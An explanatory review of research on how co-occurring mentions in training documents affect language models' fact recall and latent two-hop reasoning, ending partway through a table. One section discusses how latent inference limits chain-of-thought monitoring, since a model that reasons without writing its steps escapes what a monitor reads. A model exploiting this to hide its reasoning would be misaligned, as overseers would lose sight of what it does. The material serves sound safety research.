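# How document-level co-occurrence in training data shapes the inferences language models make internally

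## Background: training documents, paired mentions and unwritten inferences

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Developers set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by training it on an enormous collection of documents such as web pages, books, scientific papers and code. Most of the facts a model can recall come from that collection.

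Models can also connect facts to answer questions whose answers no document spells out. Often they write the connecting steps first, which is called chain of thought. Sometimes they reach a conclusion in their internal computation without writing the steps, which is called a latent inference. Models may be able to do this mainly for facts that their training documents mentioned together. Researchers test this guess by measuring document-level co-occurrence, the appearance of two names or facts in the same training document, usually by counting such documents.

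### From documents to training sequences

Models train on token sequences of a fixed length, so developers first pack their documents: they join them end to end, usually with a marker at each boundary, and cut the stream at regular intervals. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to x_L, the model's probability for the whole is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it:

P(x₁, …, x_L) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

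Training raises this product. At every position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time.

Suppose a document says that Scarlett Johansson is an actress from the United States. When the model predicts "United", the name "Johansson" is among the tokens it conditions on. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, carry information forward from earlier tokens through attention, so the weight update can strengthen a direct path from the name to the country. Now suppose a biography gives Johansson's birth year as 1984, and a sports page in a different training sequence says that the United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics. No single prediction involves both the actress and the host country. Training on the two pages changes the same weights, so the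 facts can affect each other, but neither page directly trains a link between Johansson and the host. The model has to make that link indirectly, by recalling 1984 and then using it to look up the Games.

Packing can also put two documents in the same sequence by chance. The attention mask, which sets the earlier tokens each position can use, then determines whether the model can use one document when processing the other. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, described the standard practice of the time as letting each token use everything before it in the sequence, including unrelated documents. They pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models this way and others with a mask that limited each token to its own document. The masked models did better. With sequences of about 8,000 tokens, they answered 11.0% of factual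 questions exactly right, compared with 8.0% for models trained on randomly packed documents without the mask.

Developers still differ on whether to mask attention between documents packed into the same sequence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16,000-token sequences in which each token attends only to its own document. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a study of how training corpora are formatted, reports that DeepSeek packed documents for its V3 model without such a mask, and that Meta's Llama 3 team found the mask had little effect in ordinary pretraining.

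Random documents in the same training sequence seem to act mostly as a distraction, but related ones can help. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) further trained small open models on encyclopedia articles, then tested them on questions that each required several articles. When they packed articles relevant to the same question two to a sequence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on one question set rose from 64% to 72%. The gain required attention across the document boundary. This is evidence about what models learn from documents that share a sequence, but not quite about latent inference, because the models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering.

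### A two-hop question and its parts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use an example that serves well for the whole subject. It is an unfinished sentence, along these lines, for the model to complete:

*In the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, the Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of*

"Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is a two-hop question, because answering it requires joining two facts in sequence. Each fact answers a one-hop question: when was Johansson born, and which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics? The head entity is Scarlett Johansson, whom the question names. The bridge entity is 1984, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. The answer entity is the United States. A model that writes "Johansson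 was born in 1984, and the United States hosted that summer's Games" has used a chain of thought, while one that answers "the United States" directly may have made a latent inference.

Ordinary text gives language models little direct practice at the hidden step of a two-hop inference. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that a two-hop sentence describes its bridge without naming it. After "In the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth," the next word is "the", and a model can predict that without working out that the year is 1984. The only pressure to work out the year comes from the end of the sentence, where it would help the model predict the country.

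The model may also get the country without the year. Johansson is American, so many documents put her name near "United States", and a learned association between the two gives the right completion. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues guard against two kinds. One is an association between the head entity and the answer, as here. The other is a tendency to complete a certain phrase with a popular answer, whoever the question is about. To test for the second kind, they replace the name with "the person" and discard the question if the model still gives the United States. They would discard the Johansson question anyway, because her country of birth is also the host country.

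The usual score for this ability is latent composability, the share of two-hop questions a model answers correctly without chain of thought, among those whose two single facts it gets right. If a model gets both facts right for 400 of 1,000 two-hop questions and answers 100 of those 400 correctly, its latent composability is 25%. The restriction separates failures to combine facts from missing facts, but it also means that different models are scored on different questions. Yang and colleagues therefore compare models only on questions whose single facts all of them get right. They also exclude any completion in which the bridge appears before the answer, such as "1984, United States".

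### Counting paired mentions

Three pairs of mentions matter in a two-hop question. Documents that mention Johansson (the head) with 1984 (the bridge) can teach the first fact, and documents that mention 1984 with the United States (the answer) can teach the second. Documents that mention Johansson with the United States can teach the shortcut. A clean test requires the first two pairs to be present in the training data and the third to be absent. Yang and colleagues kept only questions where the head appears with the bridge, and the bridge with the answer, at least once in a large public corpus, but the head never appears with the answer.

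Co-occurrence is counted by text search, which is inexact because one entity can have several names, such as "United States", "US" and "America". Yang and colleagues took lists of aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searched for every combination of a head alias with an answer alias. Their search ignored capitalization, so "US" presumably also matched the pronoun "us", which would inflate the count. The search also missed pages that refer to Johansson only as the star of a particular film. A correct match shows only that two names appear on the same page, and the page may not state how they are related.

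Raw counts also favour common names. "United States" appears in so many documents that it co-occurs with nearly everyone. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed overlap with what chance would produce:

PMI(x, y) = log₂( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

Here p(x) is the share of documents that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. In a corpus of a million documents, suppose the name x appears in 1,000, the name y in 2,000, and both in 50. If the names occurred independently, we would expect 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 documents to contain both. The observed 50 is 25 times that, and log₂ 25 is about 4.6. A value of zero means that the names appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means less often.

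Suppose y is a very common name, present in 300,000 of the million documents. We would then expect x and y to appear together in 300 documents by chance, so a seemingly large count of 300 gives a PMI of zero. With rare names, PMI can be high on very little evidence. If two names appear in ten documents each and share only one, their PMI is about 13.3. If they never appear together, PMI has no finite value. The plain count is often a better way to test strictly whether a model could have been trained on a document that mentions both.

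Document length complicates both measures. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* gives a median length of 244 tokens for documents in C4, a widely used web corpus, and 77,297 for the books in another collection. Two names in the same book may therefore be hundreds of pages apart, much farther than two names on a short web page. A training sequence of 8,192 tokens holds roughly a tenth of such a book, so the two names may never appear in the same sequence, even though a document-level count includes them as a pair. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, the cut points in long documents change randomly between passes over the data, so two names can share a sequence in one pass but not in the next.

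Short documents cause the reverse problem when the developer uses no mask. About 33 pages of C4's median length fit into 8,192 tokens. With the numbers above, each of the 1,000 pages that mention x would share its context with 32 random pages, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning y. That makes about 64 accidental co-occurrences, more than the 50 documents that actually contain both names. The model probably learns little from these, but a document count of zero does not prove that two names never appeared in the same context. Yang and colleagues treat the document count as the stricter test because they say training within document boundaries is standard, but Zhao and colleagues, whom they cite for this, describe the opposite as standard.

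The largest obstacle is that most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers search a proxy corpus of public text instead. Yang and colleagues used six public corpora with about 4.8 billion distinct documents to build their question set, SOCRATES, and checked the outcome against Google Search. A proxy can show that two names often appear together on the public web, but it is much weaker evidence that they never appear together in private data. The same researchers concede that they cannot know whether a developer trained on text generated from a database of facts. OLMo, an open model, is a rare exception because its training sequences are available in order, so a count of zero there means that the names never appeared together in training.

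Co-occurrence counts describe the corpus, but they don't show which documents influenced a model's output. Data attribution methods score how much each training example contributed to a given output.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Everything so far concerns facts that a model stores in its weights during training. A user can also put facts in the prompt, the text the model receives with the question, and working from those facts is called in-context reasoning. For example, if the prompt states Johansson's birth year and lists the Olympic hosts, the model can use both facts to answer, whatever its training documents contained.

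*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, on chains of Wikidata facts without chain of thought. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, every model answered all the two-hop questions. When the models had to rely on memory, they answered 37% to 64%, although they knew each single fact. Even these scores may overstate the models' ability to combine facts from memory, because the researchers filtered out chains whose ends Wikidata links directly, which is a looser filter than searching for documents that mention both ends.

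Putting both facts in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will combine them, either. When Detkov and colleagues replaced the facts with a random network of 50 to 60 points, listed in the prompt as pairs of neighbours, the same three models correctly named a point two steps from the start only 9% to 40% of the time. Smaller models struggle with far fewer facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 8-billion-parameter models that did no better than guessing among three options on a two-hop question about birth years, even though the six short sentences just before the question contained all the facts.

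### Why unwritten inference matters for oversight

Developers increasingly use models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. One common safeguard is to have a second model read what the agent does and what it writes while planning. This relies on monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in reading chains of thought, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

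The basic limit of reading a model's written reasoning is that it shows only what the model needs to write. If a model must write "1984" to get from Johansson to the host country, a reader will see that step; otherwise, the reader sees only the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied two-hop questions for this reason in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. If models could not manage even two hops without writing, the much longer reasoning behind a serious harm would probably have to be written out too.

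OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

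Developers choose the documents a model is trained on. They can delete every document that states a dangerous conclusion and still leave its premises scattered across the rest of the corpus. Whether the model can then combine those premises, without being prompted to and without writing out the steps, depends on how latent inference works. There are three views on this. The first is that a model can join facts without writing only if training brought them together, either in a single document or in a sentence that already combined them. The second is that a model can join facts from entirely separate documents if it has learned each of them well enough and in a usable form. The third is that pretraining teaches general procedures for combining information, so success depends more on how many documents demonstrated the procedure than on which names appeared in the same document.

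## Recall of single facts: what counts of paired names predict

A model that does not know when Scarlett Johansson was born cannot connect her birth year to the 1984 Olympics. All three views therefore start from the recall of single facts, and all three are consistent with the rough rule that a model is more likely to recall a fact when more training documents mention both names in it. The rule also affects tests of latent inference. Latent composability counts only questions whose single facts the model knows, so questions about rare names tend to be excluded, and those that remain are mostly about well-known people and places.

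Researchers disagree about why counts of paired names predict recall. Names that often appear together usually also appear often on their own, and the text around them contains many hints about how they are related. The model could be learning the fact from the pairing, from the frequency of each name, or from the surrounding text.

### The first counts

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used a causal model and existing data to estimate how simple statistics of the training text, such as the number of times a subject and an object appear together, affect a model's predictions. They did not train any new models. They found that pair counts influenced predictions, and took this as a sign that models rely on shallow heuristics. Later papers have described the study both as causal and as observational,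 because it infers causes from observational data.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used software to identify the entities in several pretraining corpora and sets of trivia questions. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its main entity and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

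A retraining experiment compared a model trained on a full web corpus with one trained on the same corpus without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which points to a causal link between relevant documents and accuracy. But the deleted documents made up 30% of the corpus, so the two training sets differed in much more than the chosen pairs.

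### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

Models have since become far more knowledgeable, but frequency still matters. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They checked the 8,913 references returned against bibliographic databases and scored each from 0 to 1, based on how well its details matched a real publication and whether that publication was on the topic. For 37 of the 38 models, scores were higher on topics with more published work.

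They then fitted a single formula to 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token) from four families:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarship. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The paper does not state the unit of P, but the coefficients make sense only if P is in billions.

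OpenAlex lists 1,341 works on the topic "microfinance loan repayment". For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, the size term is 1.48 × 2.61 = 3.86, and the frequency term for this topic is 0.46 × 3.13 = 1.44. Adding them and subtracting 5.19 gives 0.11, so the predicted quality is σ(0.11) = 0.53. On climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the same model's predicted quality is 0.81. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the predicted quality is 0.08 on loan repayment and 0.26 on climate change.

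Smith and colleagues motivate the formula by arguing that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. More frequent concepts leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference. Recall then depends on the ratio of signal to interference. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the formula adds a term for size to a term for frequency. They say their data are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

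Size and frequency together explain 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 models. Size alone explains 42%, and frequency adds 18 points. Within single families, they explain 74% to 94%, although two of the families had only three models each. Much of the remaining variance comes from differences between developers. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05.

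The coefficients also imply that multiplying a model's parameters by ten raises predicted quality as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,600. Large models are still weak on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, though their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion.

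This is good evidence that frequency matters, but weaker evidence about pairs. S is a count of publications on a topic, not of training documents that mention two particular names. It also affects how hard the task is, since a model asked about climate change can list the ten most famous works out of a million, while a model asked about rural school dropout has to know almost a third of everything published. A second result from the same study avoids some of this problem because it uses citation counts, and a citation usually puts an author, a title and a year side by side. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median number of citations per work was 2,419 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so larger models can recall works that are cited less often.

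### Counting entities instead of strings

A better test of pair counts needs more accurate counts than text search provides. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the whole of English Wikipedia with the entities that each passage mentions. It combined three sources: links added by Wikipedia's editors, software that matches names to database entries, and software that works out what pronouns and phrases such as "the team" refer to. This produced about 400 million labelled mentions of more than 7 million entities.

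The labels made retrieval much more accurate than string search. Even further down the list of passages retrieved for an entity, more than 97% mentioned it, while precision for string search fell as low as 27%. The counts in any study that relies on string matching, including most that use a proxy corpus, may therefore be inaccurate. Such errors usually make a relationship look weaker, so these studies may understate how closely recall follows the true counts.

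Gottesman and colleagues also trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on the labelled text, with each training sequence drawn from a single document. The models correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test about entities of varying popularity, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo 2, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%. The extra text helped mostly with rare facts.

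The counts were a less straightforward guide to what happened during training. The models learned frequent facts more than rare ones, but they also forgot the frequent ones more. They learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly than when it referred to them indirectly, a difference that a plain count of documents doesn't capture.

### Removing the pairs

Several teams have directly tested whether paired mentions cause recall by removing those mentions from the training data and training again, using different methods.

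In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and copies of the model saved during training. They looked for facts that the model began to answer correctly at one saved copy and still answered correctly later. Then they went back to the previous copy and repeated the training between the two, after replacing every document that mentioned both names in a fact. These made up between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents.

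Accuracy on the chosen facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. When the researchers made a much larger change, replacing every document that mentioned either name (17% to 44% of the documents), the model did not learn the facts at all. When they instead moved documents containing the pairs earlier in training, the model learned many, but not all, of the facts sooner.

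So documents that mention both names help a model learn a fact, but something else helps too. The stretches were only 150 to 500 training steps long, so the model may have seen the same pairs earlier. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that the model may link the two names through a chain of facts in separate documents. This experiment cannot distinguish the first explanation, which fits the view that facts must appear together, from the second, which fits the view that models can join facts they learned apart.

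Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed pairs from an entire corpus, which rules out earlier exposure as an explanation, at least in one language. They took a small model trained on English and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, using a differently edited corpus for each version of the model. They then tested each version on 500 factual questions with five answer choices each, picking wrong answers that were plausible. The last column of the table covers only the facts that the model got wrong in English, which it is unlikely to have carried over from its English training.

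| Persian training text | Persian text removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian when wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Full corpus | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Without random sentences that mention neither name | 7.8% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences that mention both names | 0.6% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 24.4% |

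Removing sentences that contained both names lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and removing every mention of the subject lowered it by 14.2. The random deletions show that losing a similar amount of text did not itself lower accuracy. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned many facts from documents where the two names appear in different sentences. The last column supports this, since accuracy falls to the level of the model without Persian only after every mention of the subject is removed. But that column covers just 240 or so facts, so a gap of six points is only suggestive.

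Document-level counts may capture something that sentence-level counts miss. Comparing against a corpus without the documents that mention both names would settle this, but the experiment did not include one. Removing every mention of the subject also removes everything else the model could learn about that subject, such as a profession or home region, from which it might guess the answer.

In another version of the corpus, the researchers replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral sentence that kept the name but none of the facts. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, lower than when the name was missing altogether. Seeing a name often does not help if the text around it is uninformative, and it may reduce accuracy, although the repetitive wording of the replacement sentences could also have lowered it.

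*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested influence functions, but it also found what looks like a much smaller effect. The researchers removed the sentences that supported facts their models had learned, including those that mentioned only one of the two names if that name was not too common. A model trained on Wikipedia dropped from 20.5% to 17.3% on facts with at least ten paired sentences.

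The net figure is the difference between larger losses and gains. The filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, about 40% of the total, and gained others that the full model had got wrong. The researchers attribute some of the gains to the test itself. With "Warsaw" gone from the training text, for instance, the model is less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The two models also saw their training data in different orders, so some of these losses and gains would probably have occurred without any filtering. The effect of removing the sentences therefore lies between the small net drop and the 40%.

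*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) went furthest and replaced nearly all names with labels. A person might be PERSON184 throughout one document, but the label did not carry over to other documents. The model could therefore follow a story about PERSON184 but could not build up knowledge of a particular person. Without supporting text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way answered 3.9% of the questions in LAMA, a test of simple facts, compared with 34.7% for the same model trained on ordinary text. With supporting text in the prompt, the model trained on labels did better, answering 48.5% compared with 43.2%.

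This shows how much stored knowledge depends on names that recur from document to document, but it is weak evidence about pairs, because anonymizing removes single and paired mentions alike. The researchers also describe anonymizing questions at test time. If they did so here, a question about where Einstein was born would have become a question about an unnamed person, which no model could answer from memory. The second result, that a model can lose nearly all its stored facts and still work well with facts in the prompt, is more useful. It is one reason to treat recall and in-context reasoning separately.

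### Recall without a matched pair

If paired mentions were necessary, recall should fall to guesswork when the count reaches zero. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models of four designs on Wikipedia and counted, for each fact in a multiple-choice test, the sentences that mention both its entities. They then fitted a curve for the probability that a model gets a fact right after x such sentences:

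F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns from each extra sentence. It ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model. With α at 0.120, the curve predicts 34% accuracy after 10 sentences, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000, so the first few sentences add far more than later ones. But the curve is too low for facts with many sentences. The same Llama model correctly answered 85% of the facts with 1,024 or more.

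At zero sentences, the curve gives an accuracy of 12% for every model, which is much higher than blind guessing would score on questions with about 32 choices on average. Christoph and colleagues suggest that the search missed some sentences that state the fact, or that the models made educated guesses from related facts. For example, if the training data shows that a person has a Polish name and worked in Kraków, a model has a good chance of picking the right country of birth, even if no sentence gives it.

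A zero in this study also rules out less than a zero in a document-level count, because two names can appear in neighbouring sentences of the same article and still count as unpaired. This probably happens a lot, since Wikipedia articles often name their subject once and then write "she" or "the company". The 12% therefore shows that a model can recall a fact despite a low count, but not that it can recall one whose names never shared a document.

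Larger models in this study gained mainly on rare facts, and did not consistently beat smaller ones on facts with more than a thousand sentences. This agrees with the results on scholarly references. In *LMEnt*, however, larger models gained mainly on pairs that appear together more often. The difference may come from the tests. PopQA, the test used in *LMEnt*, requires a model to produce the answer, while the multiple-choice test in this study only requires it to rank the right answer above the others, and weaker knowledge may be enough for that.

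### Associations and facts

A model can answer correctly without having learned the fact. If it has seen "Paris" and "France" together thousands of times, it may have learned that Paris is the capital of France, or only that "Paris" is more likely when "France" is nearby. Either would lead it to complete "The capital of France is" correctly. But the association alone would also push it towards "Paris" after "The city with the largest port in France is", where the answer is Marseille.

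In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) taught new facts to pretrained models. The models tended to learn which words go together instead of the relation between them. This was enough for simple questions but carried over poorly to questions that required reasoning with the fact. Word associations were stored in the middle layers of the network, while facts the models could reason with were stored in the lower layers.

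To fix this, Zhang, Li and Wu changed the training text so that it implied a fact without stating it outright. The model could then no longer rely on word association, and it learned the fact in a form it could reason with. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman and colleagues later found that models learn facts better when the text names the entities explicitly, but they measured recall, for which an association is often enough, whereas Zhang, Li and Wu measured what the model could do with the fact afterwards. Explicit pairs may be the best way to teach a model to recall a fact but a poor way to teach it to reason with that fact.

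Work from 2026 confirms that associations still inflate recall scores. In the Persian experiments, Oji and colleagues also tried an easier test, drawing the wrong answers at random from other questions about the same relation. The score of the model that had never seen the subjects' names in Persian rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. A Persian name makes an Iranian city more likely, which helps a model reject Berlin and Buenos Aires but not choose between Shiraz and Isfahan.

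Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 read a sample of documents that mention both names in a fact. Most were on the right topic, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer a question about the fact. So even when the pair count is high, a model may have had many chances to associate the names but few to learn the fact.

A model can therefore answer both one-hop questions correctly and still lack what it needs for the two-hop question. If it has only an association between Johansson's name and 1984, it may correctly complete a sentence about her birth but be unable to use that year to look up the Olympics. Under latent composability, this would count as a failure to combine two known facts, even though the model may never have learned the first fact in a usable form.

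## The view that facts must have been brought together in training

A model may learn two facts well without learning to connect them. According to the first of the three views, it learns to connect them internally only if a training document or sentence brings them together. Otherwise, it has to write out the intermediate step before it can use it. The case for this view consists of a short argument about probability and experiments with invented facts, where researchers know what a model has and hasn't seen.

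### A chain whose ends never meet

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that writing out intermediate steps helps a model, even though it adds no new information about the world, because training data is local. A document usually covers a few closely connected topics, so a model sees many small, overlapping clusters of facts and rarely sees two distant facts side by side. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France typically doesn't mention the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "Paris" can use the links from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate, both seen in training, instead of a direct link from France to that climate, which it has rarely seen.

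Take three variables, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, where A affects C only through B. The training data often shows A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Suppose that:

P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9

P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.9

P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1

To find the probability that C is 1 when A is 1, a model can go through both possible values of B:

P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that skips B has no data on A and C together, so it might use how often C is 1 overall. If B is 1 half the time, that is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This answer is no better than chance, even though A and B are strongly linked, and so are B and C.

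Prystawski and colleagues proved a general version of this for chains of any length. Their theorem describes an idealized learner that fits the pairs it has seen but is biased towards treating every outcome as equally likely. For neighbouring variables, its estimates are a blend of the true probability and an even split. For variables it has never seen together, only the bias applies, so its estimate is an even split. If the blend were nine parts truth to one part even split, the three probabilities above would become 0.86, 0.86 and 0.14. Going through B would then give 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76, which is still far closer to 0.82 than 0.5 is.

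However, the theorem assumes much of what would have to be shown to support the first view. Its idealized learner can pick any probability for A with C without changing its other estimates, so nothing it learns about the two links can affect that probability. A neural network stores everything in the same weights and could, in principle, learn to do the sum internally, but only experiments can show whether it does.

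Prystawski and colleagues trained small transformers on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables. Every training example gave the values of a cluster of neighbouring variables. In each network, they picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables and made sure no example contained both members of a pair. They then asked the models for the probability of one variable given the other, either directly or after generating values for other variables.

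For strongly related pairs that had appeared together in training, direct answers were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004. For the withheld pairs, the models were significantly more accurate when they generated the variables in between, but generating irrelevant variables didn't help. A model trained on examples with all 100 variables needed over three times as much training for its direct answers to match the accuracy that a model trained on clusters reached by writing out steps.

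The models did not always fall back on overall frequencies, though. They came closest when the researchers drew the clusters from an unrelated network, so that variables seen together had little to do with each other. In that case, the mean squared difference between the models' direct answers for withheld pairs and the overall frequencies was 0.02 to 0.03. With properly local data it was about 0.115, roughly the same as for pairs the models had seen together. So the models trained on local data were not just guessing the base rate for pairs they had never seen, and may have been doing the sum badly.

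### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues ran a similar test on language models already trained on ordinary text. They invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one of them, Russ (A) is married to Hay (B), who was born in a city called Showing (C).

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o (trained them further on a small set of new data). They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 triplets, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the single facts, to teach the models what kind of inference was wanted. For the other 243, it contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. They tested the models on the two-hop questions about those 243, such as which city Russ's spouse was born in.

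All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. Without a chain of thought, all four scored at chance. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers also measured the probability each model gave to the right city. This is a more sensitive test, because a model can give an answer extra probability without choosing it. The right city got about as much probability as a city picked at random from the other answers. This is what the fallback in the A–B–C example would look like, with the models answering with a city but the name Russ not making the right one more likely. Interventions on the models' internals did not help either.

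When the researchers instead put both facts in the same training document, one after the other, Llama 3 8B scored above chance. It was the only model they tested this way. It also scored above chance without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt, mixed with facts about ten other triplets.

The text between two facts in the same document also affected accuracy. A few sentences about how tall Russ and Hay are and how often they go climbing made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the model still gave the right city a higher probability than a random one. Document-level counts ignore the text between facts, so they can greatly overstate how much useful exposure a model has had to two facts together.

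It is also unclear whether the model was combining facts when it succeeded. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, the model can learn to predict the second directly from the first, skipping Hay. If so, the same-document result shows that joint exposure lets a model give the right answer, but not that it teaches the model to make the inference.

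Newer models also combine facts from the prompt much better than facts from memory, and the gap remains for longer chains. When Detkov and colleagues put the facts in the prompt, their three large models correctly answered at least 94% of three-hop questions. From memory, they correctly answered no more than 12% of four-hop questions, although they knew every fact. Smaller models can struggle even when the facts appear together in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, the 8-billion-parameter models did at most slightly better than guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

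The final experiment by Balesni and colleagues counts against the view. They taught Llama 3 8B facts about the tastes and backgrounds of fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Then they asked it about real properties of the things named in those facts, such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model had learned from ordinary text that Martin Odersky created Scala, but it had never seen a document that mentioned both Nadia and Odersky.

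Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, it correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, or roughly 30% of those whose real fact it knew. This is far from reliable but well above chance, and a learned association between Nadia and Odersky can't explain it. A model can therefore combine two facts that never appeared in the same document, at least when one of them comes from pretraining.

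Balesni and colleagues don't know why one natural fact makes such a difference. In preliminary experiments, they ruled out differences in learning rate, number of passes over the data and paraphrasing. They also point out that each invented bridge appeared in only two single facts, which may have been too few for training to favor a general method. Scala, by contrast, probably appears in thousands of documents and in many kinds of sentence. Some of those sentences may already combine the fact about its creator with another fact, for instance by mentioning the creator of a company's main language without naming the language. If so, the results are still consistent with a weaker version of the view, that training must have combined at least one of the two facts with something else, though not necessarily with the other.

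### A hundred thousand synthetic people

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a model that has already learned most of what it knows, so it may be a poor guide to what pretraining does. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small models from scratch on facts about 100,000 synthetic people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two halves and kept all friendships and enmities within each half.

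The training text included five versions of each person's biography, with the facts in different orders. For half of the people, the researchers also added composed statements, which join a person to a fact about their friend or enemy. Some leave out the friend's or enemy's name, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Others include it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". The researchers wrote these statements as ordinary sentences, as database-style entries or as both. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the people in this half. They then tested it on the remaining quarter, and on the other half of the people, who had never appeared in a composed statement.

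The table gives the share of questions that the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, answered correctly without a chain of thought.

| Text added for the composed half | Two-hop, composed half | Single facts, other half | Two-hop, other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as database entries | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Sentences without the bridge | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Sentences with the bridge | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
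| Database entries without the bridge | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
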